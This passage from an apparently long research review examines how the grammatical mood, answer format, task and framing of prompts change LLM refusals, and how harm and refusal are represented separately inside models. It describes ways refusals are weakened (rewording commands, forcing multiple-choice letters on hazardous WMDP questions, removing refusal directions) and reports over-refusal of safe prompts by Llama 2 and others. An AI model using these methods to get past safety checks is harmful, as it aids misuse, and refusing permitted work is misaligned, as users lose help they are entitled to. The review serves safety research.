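| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 97% |

A rewording that raised the chance on a single try from 1% to 5% would therefore add 30 points to the ten-try score, while one that raised it from 30% to 60% would add less than 3. The published increases don't measure how much the wording matters on a single try, and a model with a larger published increase may even be less affected by that measure.

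The formula assumes that every prompt has the same chance of being answered, so it gives the greatest magnification possible for a given average rate. If a model always answered five prompts in 100 and never answered the others, its score would be 5% however many times anyone tried. Real models fall between these two cases. For Gemma-2 2B, the worst form added 60 points over ten tries. It added 24 points when the model gave only its single most likely reply, which is still a large effect for a change in grammar. The larger figure is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could obtain, while the smaller one is closer to what happens when somebody asks once.

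The eight versions may not all ask for the same thing, since rewording a request can make it milder. The team instructed the rewriting model to preserve the meaning and checked samples for grammar and correct form, but the paper reports no separate check on meaning. If some of the harmful prompts did become milder, a model that answered them was partly responding to the lesser harm.

WildGuard offers some protection, because only harmful replies counted. But a yes-or-no label can't show whether the reply to a reworded prompt was as useful to an attacker as the reply to the original command would have been. Readers who hadn't seen the original commands could write down what each rewording asks for, and a second group could compare the replies for usable detail. Either check would considerably strengthen the result.

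The commands are in the benchmark's original wording, while a language model wrote all the other versions. The test includes no commands reworded as different commands, so it can't fully separate the effect of changing the grammar from the effect of rewriting in general. The original commands are also public, and developers may have trained their models to refuse them or very similar prompts. The statements in the Gemma table are some evidence against this explanation, because they are machine rewrites too and Gemma refused 98 of them.

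All the prompts are in English, so it is unclear whether the effect appears in languages that mark commands differently or use them less freely. All 16 models are open, and the newest dates from late 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the current frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Developers can change refusal behaviour a good deal between generations, so the figures shouldn't be assumed to apply to those models.

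### Keeping the form and changing the content

The opposite kind of minimal pair keeps the grammar fixed and changes what the user asks for. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, then edited them slightly to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. One safe prompt is about killing a Python process (a running program), and its counterpart replaces the process with a person. Other safe prompts use figures of speech or concern historical events or fictional characters. Every prompt is a one-sentence question.

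With Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), Llama 2 70B refused 38% of the safe questions outright and partly refused another 22%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned the user about illegal drugs. Without the system prompt, outright refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 refused 6% of the safe questions outright and answered only one of the unsafe ones.

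Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words. XSTest contains only questions, so command form can't have caused these refusals. Alarming words alone were enough to cause them, at least in Llama 2. A study of grammar therefore has to control for vocabulary too, because replacing an alarming verb with a neutral noun changes both.

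Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on thousands of prompts from ten public collections, one of which was XSTest. Jordan describes the older collections of safe prompts that look unsafe as close to saturated, meaning that the models now answer nearly all of them. XSTest has been public for three years, so some of the improvement may come from training on it or on similar prompts.

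This is the closest evidence we have on frontier models, but it doesn't fill the gap that *Mood Matters* leaves, because a model could answer every safe question in XSTest and still refuse the same requests when they are phrased as commands.

### Effects of form where nothing is harmful

Several studies suggest that the grammatical form of a request affects other model behaviour as well as refusals, although their evidence is mixed. If so, refusal training may not fully explain the effect.

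A system prompt is largely a list of commands from the developer. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, divided the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into 56 blocks. A Google model translated them into Mandarin, French and Spanish. Mason then measured how well four models followed 22 of the blocks in each language, with the user always writing in English.

One block of instructions listed the tools the model should avoid while saving changes to code. Mason rewrote it from conditional instructions into a flat list of facts, with "X: disabled" instead of "NEVER use X". The variation in obedience between languages fell by 81%. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for most of the change, while the Gemini model ignored the block in every language and version. Mason ranked this change against the changes for 21 blocks that had not been rewritten. It ranked first, which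 gives a p-value of 1 in 22, or 0.045, the lowest this ranking can give. If a single untouched block had shown a larger change, the result would not have been significant.

Mason also studied how the blocks affect one another, running the detailed tests only on Claude Haiku 4.5. In English, removing any block made the model follow the prompt less well overall. In Spanish, removing a block usually made it follow the prompt better, as if the instructions were interfering with one another. Rewriting three of the eleven Spanish commands as descriptions reversed this pattern and also changed how the model handled some blocks that Mason hadn't rewritten. Mason's explanation is that commands carry a different social force in different languages, and that models have learned these conventions from their training text.

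The experiment doesn't isolate grammatical mood, because the rewriting also turned procedures into lists, which might be easier to follow in any mood. Mason's classification of the blocks also counts plain commands such as "Do X" as declarative. No native speaker checked the translations, and each test ran only three times. A direct test would change the mood of the Spanish commands and keep their layout the same.

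Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, tested how wording affects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They wrote 300 requests for relationship advice in four grammatical moods, so "Should I stop feeling this way?" also appeared as "Tell me if I should stop feeling this way". Each also had a second version that presumed the user was right, such as "I don't have to stop feeling this way, right?" After giving the resulting 2,400 prompts to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, they concluded that mood alone made no systematic difference to sycophancy, and that the point of view implied in the prompt mattered more, especially after a follow-up question.

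Human raters in the study found excessive reassurance in 64% of GPT-5 Mini's first replies to statements and 46% of its first replies to commands. The automated scores were similar, at 65% and 44%. With 300 prompts in each form, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the moods rank differently on the other kinds of sycophancy measured, and the human and automated scores often disagree, in one case by 79% to 23%. The study supports the conclusion that mood has no consistent effect across all these measures, but not that it has no effect at all.

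*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports a clearer pattern on one of its datasets, AITA, which is named after an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. All six models had lower sycophancy scores for questions than for plain statements at each of three levels of commitment to the claim. At the middle level, Claude Sonnet scored 0.04 for questions and 0.20 for statements. At the highest level, the three Claude models scored higher for commands than for statements.

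The design of the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. In *Sweet Talkers*, three of the four moods share the same opening statement of the user's situation, and only the closing sentence changes. Every version includes the user's view, so the model can still agree with it. Turning the claim itself from a statement into a question is a larger change, because the user no longer asserts it. In speech-act terms, this changes the force as well as the mood, and a model may reasonably respond to that change.

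### When the request dictates the form of the answer

The answer format a user asks for also affects refusal. Developers often measure dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options and, where necessary, rephrased the questions to stand alone. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each open-ended question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times.

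Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies, and Qwen in about 1%. The refusals were concentrated in certain questions, some of which Llama refused in most of its ten attempts. In multiple-choice form, both models refused almost none of the questions, including the ones often refused in open-ended form. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the others, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the open-ended refusals. When Epifantsev and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt separately, they found that the drop in refusals came mainly from the instruction about the format of the answer. Many of the refusals remained when the prompt only described the task as a multiple-choice question.

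However, the model's task differs slightly between the two formats. In a multiple-choice question, the user has already supplied the correct answer along with three wrong ones, and the model only has to pick it out. An open answer could give more help to someone who didn't know where to start. A model that picked a letter but refused to explain might be making a sensible distinction, though the near-total absence of refusals suggests that the model is less discriminating than that.

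Either way, a multiple-choice score is evidence of what a model knows, but only weak evidence of what it would refuse in conversation. Epifantsev and colleagues also cite Gringras (2026), who found that switching between the two formats changed safety scores by 5 to 20 points on identical items.

Llama's hidden states changed with the format too. At layer 11, the open questions that it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored below 0.04, close to the 0.03 of ordinary harmless prompts. Disabling ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that push the model towards an answer letter raised the probability that Llama would begin its reply with its usual refusal word from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling other heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Choosing a letter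 therefore seems to compete with refusing, but these heads account for only a small part of the lost refusals, and the same intervention didn't restore refusal in Qwen.

A low score on the refusal direction could mean that Llama no longer represented the question as hazardous, or that it still did, but this no longer led to a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues measured only the refusal direction, so they can't tell which happened.

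## Whether harm is encoded apart from the decision to refuse

If Llama still represented the multiple-choice questions as hazardous when it didn't refuse them, it must represent harm and refusal separately. Any claim that grammar affects refusal but not the representation of harm also depends on this separation. If one signal represented both, a rewording that lowered refusal would lower the harm signal too.

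Most prompt sets, including the one used to find the refusal direction, can't show whether a model represents harm separately from its decision to refuse, because the model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones. The informative prompts are harmful ones that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### The end of the instruction and the end of the prompt

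Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sorted plainly worded prompts into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused. Their experiment relies on the last two groups, where the model's response doesn't match the prompt's harmfulness, to test whether its hidden states reflect harmfulness or refusal.

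Zhao and colleagues read the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply. These tokens differ because a chat program wraps the user's message in a template, which adds a few special tokens to mark where the message ends and the reply begins. By either token, the model has processed the entire instruction, so it could hold the same information at both. But the team had noticed that refusals depended heavily on the template's closing tokens, which suggested that the decision to refuse is made there.

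At each token they located the cluster of refused harmful prompts and the cluster of answered harmless ones, then checked which was closer to each mismatched prompt. One of their measures is a difference between two cosine similarities:

s = cos(h, refused harmful cluster) − cos(h, answered harmless cluster)

Here h is the hidden state of the mismatched prompt. A positive s means h is closer to the refused harmful prompts, and a negative s means it is closer to the answered harmless ones.

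| Mismatched group | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The hidden states at the end of the instruction reflected whether it was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt reflected whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens. The last token of the instruction was the only one whose hidden states reflected harm in every model, both for harmful instructions the model accepted and for harmless ones it refused.

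The online post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises a rival explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt. The hidden states there might still follow how harmful the model judges the prompt to be, even when that judgment is wrong. A model that mistook a harmful prompt for a harmless one would answer it, and the prompt would join the harmless cluster. This explanation is less likely because the hidden states a few tokens earlier sort the prompts correctly, although the model could revise its judgment in between.

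When an instruction is a question, its last token is often the question mark. The clusters at this token could therefore partly reflect punctuation, unless the harmful and harmless prompts contain similar shares of questions.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues used steering to test what the two signals do. They computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the last token of the instruction, and a refusal direction in the same way at the end of the prompt. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either one to harmless prompts made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them, so counting refusals couldn't show whether the directions represented different things.

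The team therefore devised a task in which recognizing harm and refusing require opposite answers. They described what a user wanted, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A word like "Certainly" normally opens a helpful reply and "No" goes with a refusal, but in this test "Certainly" is the correct answer for a harmful prompt.

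| What the user wants | Answer before steering | Steering | Usual answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | Add harmfulness | "Certainly" |
| To make a cake | "No" | Add refusal | "No" |
| Something harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract harmfulness | "No" |
| Something harmful | "Certainly" | Add refusal | "No" |

Steering a model along the harmfulness direction makes it refuse a harmless request, and makes it answer "Certainly" when asked whether such a request could cause harm. The direction must therefore do more than promote the vocabulary of refusal.

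The refusal direction leaves the answer about the cake at "No" but changes the answer about the harmful request from "Certainly" to "No". This change shows that the push is strong enough to affect the answer. If the direction represented harm, it would have reinforced "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues conclude that it prompts the model to produce words of refusal without changing how the model assesses the request.

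One reader objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, because a model that says a cake is harmless has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. The "refusal rate" in the results is the share of "No" answers. If the refusal direction produces "No" instead of a real refusal, perhaps it doesn't control refusal at all.

The team replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name. The direction leads the model to produce words that express refusal, and those words vary with context. In this test the prompt allows only "Certainly" or "No". Without that restriction, they expected the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No". They left open whether models represent the general idea of declining or only learn to produce certain words after certain prompts.

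The objection limits what we can claim the refusal direction represents, but the contrast between the two directions still holds. Only the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm in the way a change in perceived harm should.

### How harm leads to refusal

A low cosine similarity between the two directions is weak evidence by itself, because the directions come from different tokens. Hidden states at a template token may differ from those at the end of an instruction for reasons unrelated to harm. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a check. They computed both directions from prompts, then another pair from the first 32 tokens of the models' replies. The new harmfulness direction separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the new refusal direction separated refusals from harmful replies to the same prompts.

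At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the two harmfulness directions were similar to each other even though they came from different parts of the conversation, and so were the two refusal directions. The harmfulness directions were nearly at right angles to the refusal directions, so the difference between harmfulness and refusal can't come only from the choice of token.

However, the separation between harmfulness and refusal depends on depth, as it does for truth and negation. In the same model, harmfulness and refusal were most similar around layer 12, where Chua and colleagues describe all four directions as a single entangled subspace. They became less similar in later layers. The team found the same structure in five model families.

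*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that two open chat models have separate sets of features for harm and refusal, and that changing the harm features changes the refusal features downstream.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced the connection through the parts of each layer. A layer first runs an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The team compared 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained probes on each part's output to measure how well it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. For refusal, they estimated which word the model would produce next if the current hidden state went straight to the output:

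refusal score = log(total weight of refusal words) − log(total weight of compliance words)

An update that raises this score by 1.1 roughly triples the weight of refusal words relative to compliance words. Comparing the rise for harmful prompts with the rise for harmless ones shows how much an update contributes to refusing harmful prompts in particular, rather than everything.

Harm was readable before assistant training, most clearly from the attention steps in early layers, and the training didn't make it systematically more readable. It did increase the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 models, and the median share of their positive contributions that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Altering attention in earlier layers shifted the refusal score, and restoring the later MLP updates to their original values removed much of that shift.

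In six Qwen models that can reason before they answer, harm could be read from their internal representations throughout the reasoning, although less clearly in the middle. The MLPs contributed little to refusal during the reasoning but a great deal at the start of the answer. They made the same large contribution at the start of the answer when reasoning was switched off.

Weng and colleagues took most of their before-and-after measurements at different tokens, because the untrained models don't use a chat template. They also compared six pairs on identical input at the same position, and the MLP contribution still rose. The evidence about harm is weaker, because a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts in an untrained model might be detecting topic or vocabulary. If the signal represents harm, refusal training mostly teaches a model to act on information it already has.

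### A detector that reads the harm signal

The harm signal can remain when refusal fails, so developers could use it to catch harmful requests that the model is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues built a detector for this, called Latent Guard. It labels a prompt harmful or harmless according to which cluster the model's hidden state for that prompt falls into, regardless of whether the model is about to refuse. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content.

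The test included harmful prompts that the models had failed to refuse because they were disguised in one of three ways. Latent Guard with Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of those that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Zhao and colleagues highlight this result, but they describe Latent Guard's overall performance as competitive with Llama Guard 3 and better in some cases. Latent Guard also did particularly well at recognising harmless prompts that a model had wrongly refused. This matters because a detector that called every prompt harmful would score 100% on the persuasion prompts.

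Some of the disguised prompts strongly suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, so a detector could still use the harm signal when the refusal signal had failed. The detector still missed one prompt in four. Retraining models to accept harmful instructions also changed the harm signal little, so the detector kept working on models that no longer refused those instructions.

Latent Guard needs access to hidden states, which a model's developer has but an outside customer usually doesn't. The three disguises were adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates, so the results don't show whether the harm signal survives a simple change of grammatical mood.

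### Refusal is more than one direction

So far, this report has treated refusal as a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for other refusal directions. They started with a random direction and adjusted it step by step, instead of averaging hidden states, until it met three conditions. Adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones while leaving replies to harmless requests mostly unchanged.

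They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane and contains directions such as (0.6, 0.8). If refusal had only one direction, then b₁ and b₂ might each work, but not everything between them.

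The team found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

Removing one direction can change a model's activity along another, even when the two are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues took a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one and removed it from the hidden states. Activity along the usual direction also fell in later layers, because the layers in between combine their inputs in non-linear ways. The team therefore defined a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves activity along the other unchanged at every layer examined. They found several directions that approximately met this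 standard, each with less effect on refusal than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one.

Some of these independent directions may represent harm. The search optimised directions for their effect on refusal, and Zhao and colleagues had shown that a harmfulness direction can cause refusals too. Reply inversion could help identify which directions represent harm, since a harmfulness direction should turn "No" into "Certainly". Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

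Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. They may lack the ability, or the request may be too incomplete to act on. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including hate speech, unsupported requests, questions that treat the model as human, and wrongful refusals of harmless prompts. Each direction came from 32 prompts of one kind and 32 harmless prompts.

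In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to zero. Directions for refusals based on safety or policy were more similar to one another than to those for refusals based on ability or missing information. This grouping is more informative than the exact figures, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting the same harmless prompts, which by itself raises the similarities, while the noise in averages of 32 prompts lowers them. The grouping also fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of harm, more so than harmfulness directions.

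The directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused, despite their different angles. Joad and colleagues steered three models on 200 prompts, 50 from each of the four combinations of harm and refusal. At the steering strengths in their main comparison, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. Small differences wouldn't show up in rates this close to 100%, but they also report similar trade-offs at weaker strengths.

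Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that they should have refused for other reasons. A sparse autoencoder also revealed a mix of shared and specific features, with a core set common to many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to a few.

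Recognition and refusal can also be separate when the reason not to comply is something other than harm. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found that a direction for recognising that a problem is impossible had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction across 11 models. The models rarely used standard refusal language for impossible problems, even when their hidden states distinguished these problems from solvable ones.

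### Changing the words of a refusal

Joad's directions differed most in the kind of refusal they produced. Directions for incomplete requests produced terse expressions of confusion, and directions for questions that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't. These are differences in the form of the reply, which is easy to confuse with the form of the request. A direction that changes "I can't help with that" to "That would be dangerous" may have nothing to do with whether the user wrote a command or a question.

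In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tried to change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. They gave Gemma-2-9B questions about its own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?", which it normally declines or deflects with remarks about being a language model. Then they added a direction that separated harmful prompts from ordinary factual ones, and counted how often phrases from a list including "harmful", "illegal" and "I cannot provide" appeared in the replies.

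| Steering strength | Listed phrases per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 |

Random directions of the same size gave values between 1.13 and 2.16. The replies stayed coherent, and more than 80% still counted as refusals at every steering strength. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the steered model responded that it could not provide "any information that could be used to harm others".

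Each average covers only ten prompts, but the median also rose, from 1.02 to 11.32, and every reply at the highest strength contained some of the listed phrases, so a few prompts don't account for the increase. The effect also appeared in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where the rate rose from 1.72 to 6.37 at a strength of 1.0. Steering in the other direction, to make refusals of harmful requests sound more like remarks about being a language model, worked much less well, raising the rate of such remarks from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

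The decision to refuse may not have stayed as constant as intended. Khindkar and Povarova's refusal count includes deflections. In a related test on 20 prompts, a language model judged 35% of Gemma's unsteered replies to such questions to be deflections and 65% outright refusals. When asked for its safety guidelines, Gemma introduced itself as an AI assistant without steering but refused explicitly with it. Because the phrase list includes "I cannot provide", some of the increase could come from deflections turning into explicit refusals.

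Even if the decision stayed the same, the direction might change only the vocabulary of the reply, or it might make the model represent a question about its instructions as harmful, which would then change the vocabulary. Khindkar and Povarova took their direction from the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states reflected refusal more than harm. That favours the first explanation but doesn't establish it. Asking the steered model whether the question could cause harm would test this more directly.

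Another doubt is that some of what Khindkar and Povarova added to Gemma's hidden states may have been a signal for commands. Seven of the ten harmful prompts used to compute the direction are commands, while eight of the ten ordinary ones are questions. In the toy model with one number for harm and one for command form, this imbalance would produce the direction (2, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the true harm direction (2, 0).

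## Whether the kind of request is encoded apart from its harmfulness

A model can represent harm separately from refusal and still mix its representation of harm with grammatical form. To check for this, Klerings and colleagues trained a harm probe on commands and tested it on all eight grammatical forms in their study.

### A harm probe trained only on commands

They used the same 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on related topics. For each prompt, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens, which gave one list of numbers per layer. They trained the probe on 70% of the prompts, in command form only. At each layer they subtracted the training average, then computed one centroid (average position) for the harmful commands and another for the harmless ones. A new prompt with hidden state h gets a score like the one Zhao and colleagues used:

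s = cos(h, harmful centroid) − cos(h, harmless centroid)

They averaged this score over the layers and classed a prompt as harmful if the result was zero or more. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless training prompts, subtracting the average makes the two centroids opposite vectors, so s is twice the cosine similarity to the harmful centroid. The method therefore amounts to a difference-in-means probe with a cut-off halfway between harmful and harmless commands.

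The test set was the remaining 30% of the prompts, in all eight forms. Accuracy was about 70% for each form. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm when the wording changes, so something else must cause the failures to refuse.

Guessing would score 50%. On 60 test prompts, 70% means about 42 correct answers instead of 30, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The result is still evidence against a harm signal that exists only for commands, since accuracy on the other forms would then fall to about 50%.

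It is weaker evidence against a mixed signal. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless commands form two bell curves of equal width, with the cut-off halfway between them. An accuracy of 70% puts their centres about one standard deviation apart. Now suppose that turning a command into a question lowers every score by the same amount, as a mixed signal would:

| How far the change of form lowers the scores | Harmful questions classed correctly | Harmless questions classed correctly | Overall accuracy |
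|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Half as far as removing the harm would | 50% | 85% | 68% |
| As far as removing the harm would | 30% | 94% | 62% |

A model in which form counted half as much as harm would lose only two points of accuracy, or about one prompt in 60. The probe would miss many more harmful questions than harmful commands, but fewer false alarms would offset most of these extra misses. Separate error rates for harmful and harmless prompts would show this shift, but Klerings and colleagues give only the overall accuracy.

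A probe accuracy of 70% also doesn't show that a model recognised the particular harmful prompts it answered. Gemma-2 2B answered between 10 and 24 of the 100 harmful prompts in each of the six forms that weakened its refusals. A probe that is wrong three times in ten would misclassify about 30 of the 100. All the answered prompts could be among those 30, so the model may have failed to recognise the harm rather than to act on it. Comparing the harm scores of answered and refused prompts within each form would help to settle this, as a similar comparison did when Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal.

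The models probably hold more information about harm than this probe recovers. A classifier that labeled a command harmful whenever the model refused it, and harmless otherwise, would have an accuracy of 82% for Qwen-2.5 7B, 87% for Apertus 8B and 90% for Gemma-2 9B on the harmful commands and the similar harmless ones. Averaging over every token and layer may blur a signal that is clearer at particular places, such as the last token of the instruction.

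Harm probes often score much higher than 70%, but usually on easier comparisons. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a stable direction separating harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models, using only 100 labelled examples of each kind. It also cautions that such a direction doesn't isolate a unique feature of the model's computation. The direction could combine harm with topic, vocabulary and phrasing.

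In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on harmful requests from AdvBench and everyday ones from Alpaca, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but only one asked for something harmful. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on broad collections to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. Schwarz also trained probes on matched pairs for three of the models, and these recovered the distinction, so those models did encode information that the original probes had missed.

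AUROC and accuracy aren't interchangeable, but the comparison suggests that 70% on similar prompts may be more informative than 99% on unrelated ones. However, the harmless prompts in Klerings and colleagues' test only cover related topics and may not contain equally alarming words. Rewording a prompt keeps most of its nouns, so a probe that detected alarming words could also score the same on all eight forms.

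### The same text under different tasks

The opening verb of a command can matter as much as its grammatical mood. "Translate this letter" and "Answer this letter" are both commands, but they call for different tasks. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B represents five tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, translating it, rephrasing it, decrypting it, and answering a question from supplied passages. The text could be harmless, alarming but safe, or harmful.

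In speech-act terms, changing the task changes what the user wants the hearer to do, which is part of the request's content. Grammatical mood hardly varies here because nearly all the instructions are commands. The experiment does bear on the distinction between use and mention. Someone who asks for the sentiment of a sentence about killing is quoting the sentence, not asking how to kill anyone, and Maskey and colleagues count a refusal to judge its sentiment as an over-refusal.

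A probe identified which of the five tasks a prompt contained with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. The team expected this because each task has its own fixed wording. A probe could identify the translation prompts by detecting the word "Translate", without any information about what translating is.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), a study of the steps a model takes while reasoning, controls for this by comparing the hidden states of the same word in different kinds of step. These states were largely intermingled in early layers and gradually separated by kind of step in middle and late layers. A similar comparison of words that occur in both translation and sentiment prompts would show where Llama starts to represent the task itself.

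Maskey and colleagues also measured how well the prompts clustered, using a score that runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart. The score peaked at 0.45, at layer 12, when they grouped the prompts by task. It reached at most 0.17, in later layers, when they grouped prompts within a single task by whether Llama refused. The over-refused prompts lay among the answered prompts for the same task rather than near the refused harmful ones.

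They then computed two refusal directions:

harmful-refusal direction = mean of refused harmful prompts − mean of answered harmless prompts

over-refusal direction = mean of refused harmless prompts − mean of answered harmless prompts

At layer 17, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.41, a partial overlap. The paper concludes that the same direction works for harmful requests across tasks, while the mechanism behind over-refusal varies by task.

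The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. All 48 over-refusals in the original dataset came from two tasks, translation (28) and sentiment analysis (20). The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so the two directions may partly reflect that difference. A probe separated the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer, but Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that it may have picked up differences in wording. However, the shared average tends to raise the similarity between the two directions, as it does with Joad and colleagues' directions.

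They later extended the dataset to 12 tasks and 3,725 prompts. The table shows how often Llama refused the harmless prompts in some of these tasks:

| Task | Harmless prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49 | 37% |
| Sentiment analysis | 47 | 28% |
| Picking out keywords | 645 | 24% |
| Drafting a message | 186 | 6% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 186 | 2% |
| Shuffling the words | 186 | 1% |
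| Decryption | 60 | 0% |

If the texts were comparable, these refusals don't increase with the amount of sensitive material the answer would contain. Llama refused to list keywords far more often than it refused to label parts of speech, even though a keyword list repeats only a few words of the text and labelling repeats all of them. The model may have learned to associate only some tasks with danger, or it may recognise alarming text less well when an unusual instruction surrounds it.

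On the larger dataset, the similarity between the two refusal directions was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3 4B. Maskey and colleagues also measured how well one direction could summarise the separate directions for each task. In Llama, it captured 80% of the harmful-refusal directions and 47% of the over-refusal directions, a gap of 33 points. The gap was 6 points in Gemma-3 4B and 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they regard the result for over-refusal as established only in Llama.

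Steering experiments give some evidence that refusal itself depends on the task. Removing the harmful-refusal direction from Llama's hidden states cut over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also cut correct refusals from 65% to 20%. A method that adjusted the steering to each task did better on both measures. It eliminated over-refusals and left correct refusals at 30%, though that is still less than half the original rate.

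### Training a network to split goal from framing

Users can also keep both the task and the topic and change the story around them. For example, one user might ask directly for advice on avoiding drunk driving, while a novelist might ask for a scene in which two colleagues discuss how to get home safely after drinking. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) calls what the user wants the goal and how the user presents it the framing. These two requests have the same goal but different framings. Both could be commands, so framing is not the same as grammatical mood.

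The GoalFrameBench dataset is meant to help detect prompts whose framing hides a harmful goal. It starts with harmful and harmless prompts from existing safety collections. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote each prompt with new framings for the same goal, and again with new goals in the same framing. The dataset also includes each goal as a request without any framing, for a total of 6,269 prompts. These prompts form 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 that share a framing.

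Their method, ReDAct, adds a small network to a language model without changing the model itself. Two branches of this network turn a hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector, and a third part tries to rebuild the original hidden state from both. Training minimises

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × overlap + reconstruction error

The contrastive loss pulls matching prompts together. For the goal vectors, each pair with the same goal contributes

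−log [ exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + Σ exp(b/τ)) ]

where a is the dot product of the pair's goal vectors, each b is the dot product with a prompt that has a different goal, and τ is 0.1. With a single comparison prompt, a and b both at 0.5 give a loss of 0.69. Raising a to 0.9 and lowering b to 0.1 cuts the loss to about 0.0003. The framing vectors have a matching term, computed from pairs that share a framing.

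The overlap is the average squared dot product of the goal and framing vectors, so training pushes them towards right angles. The reconstruction error penalizes the network for discarding information to achieve this. The team also tried another training step meant to remove goal information from the framing vector and framing information from the goal vector.

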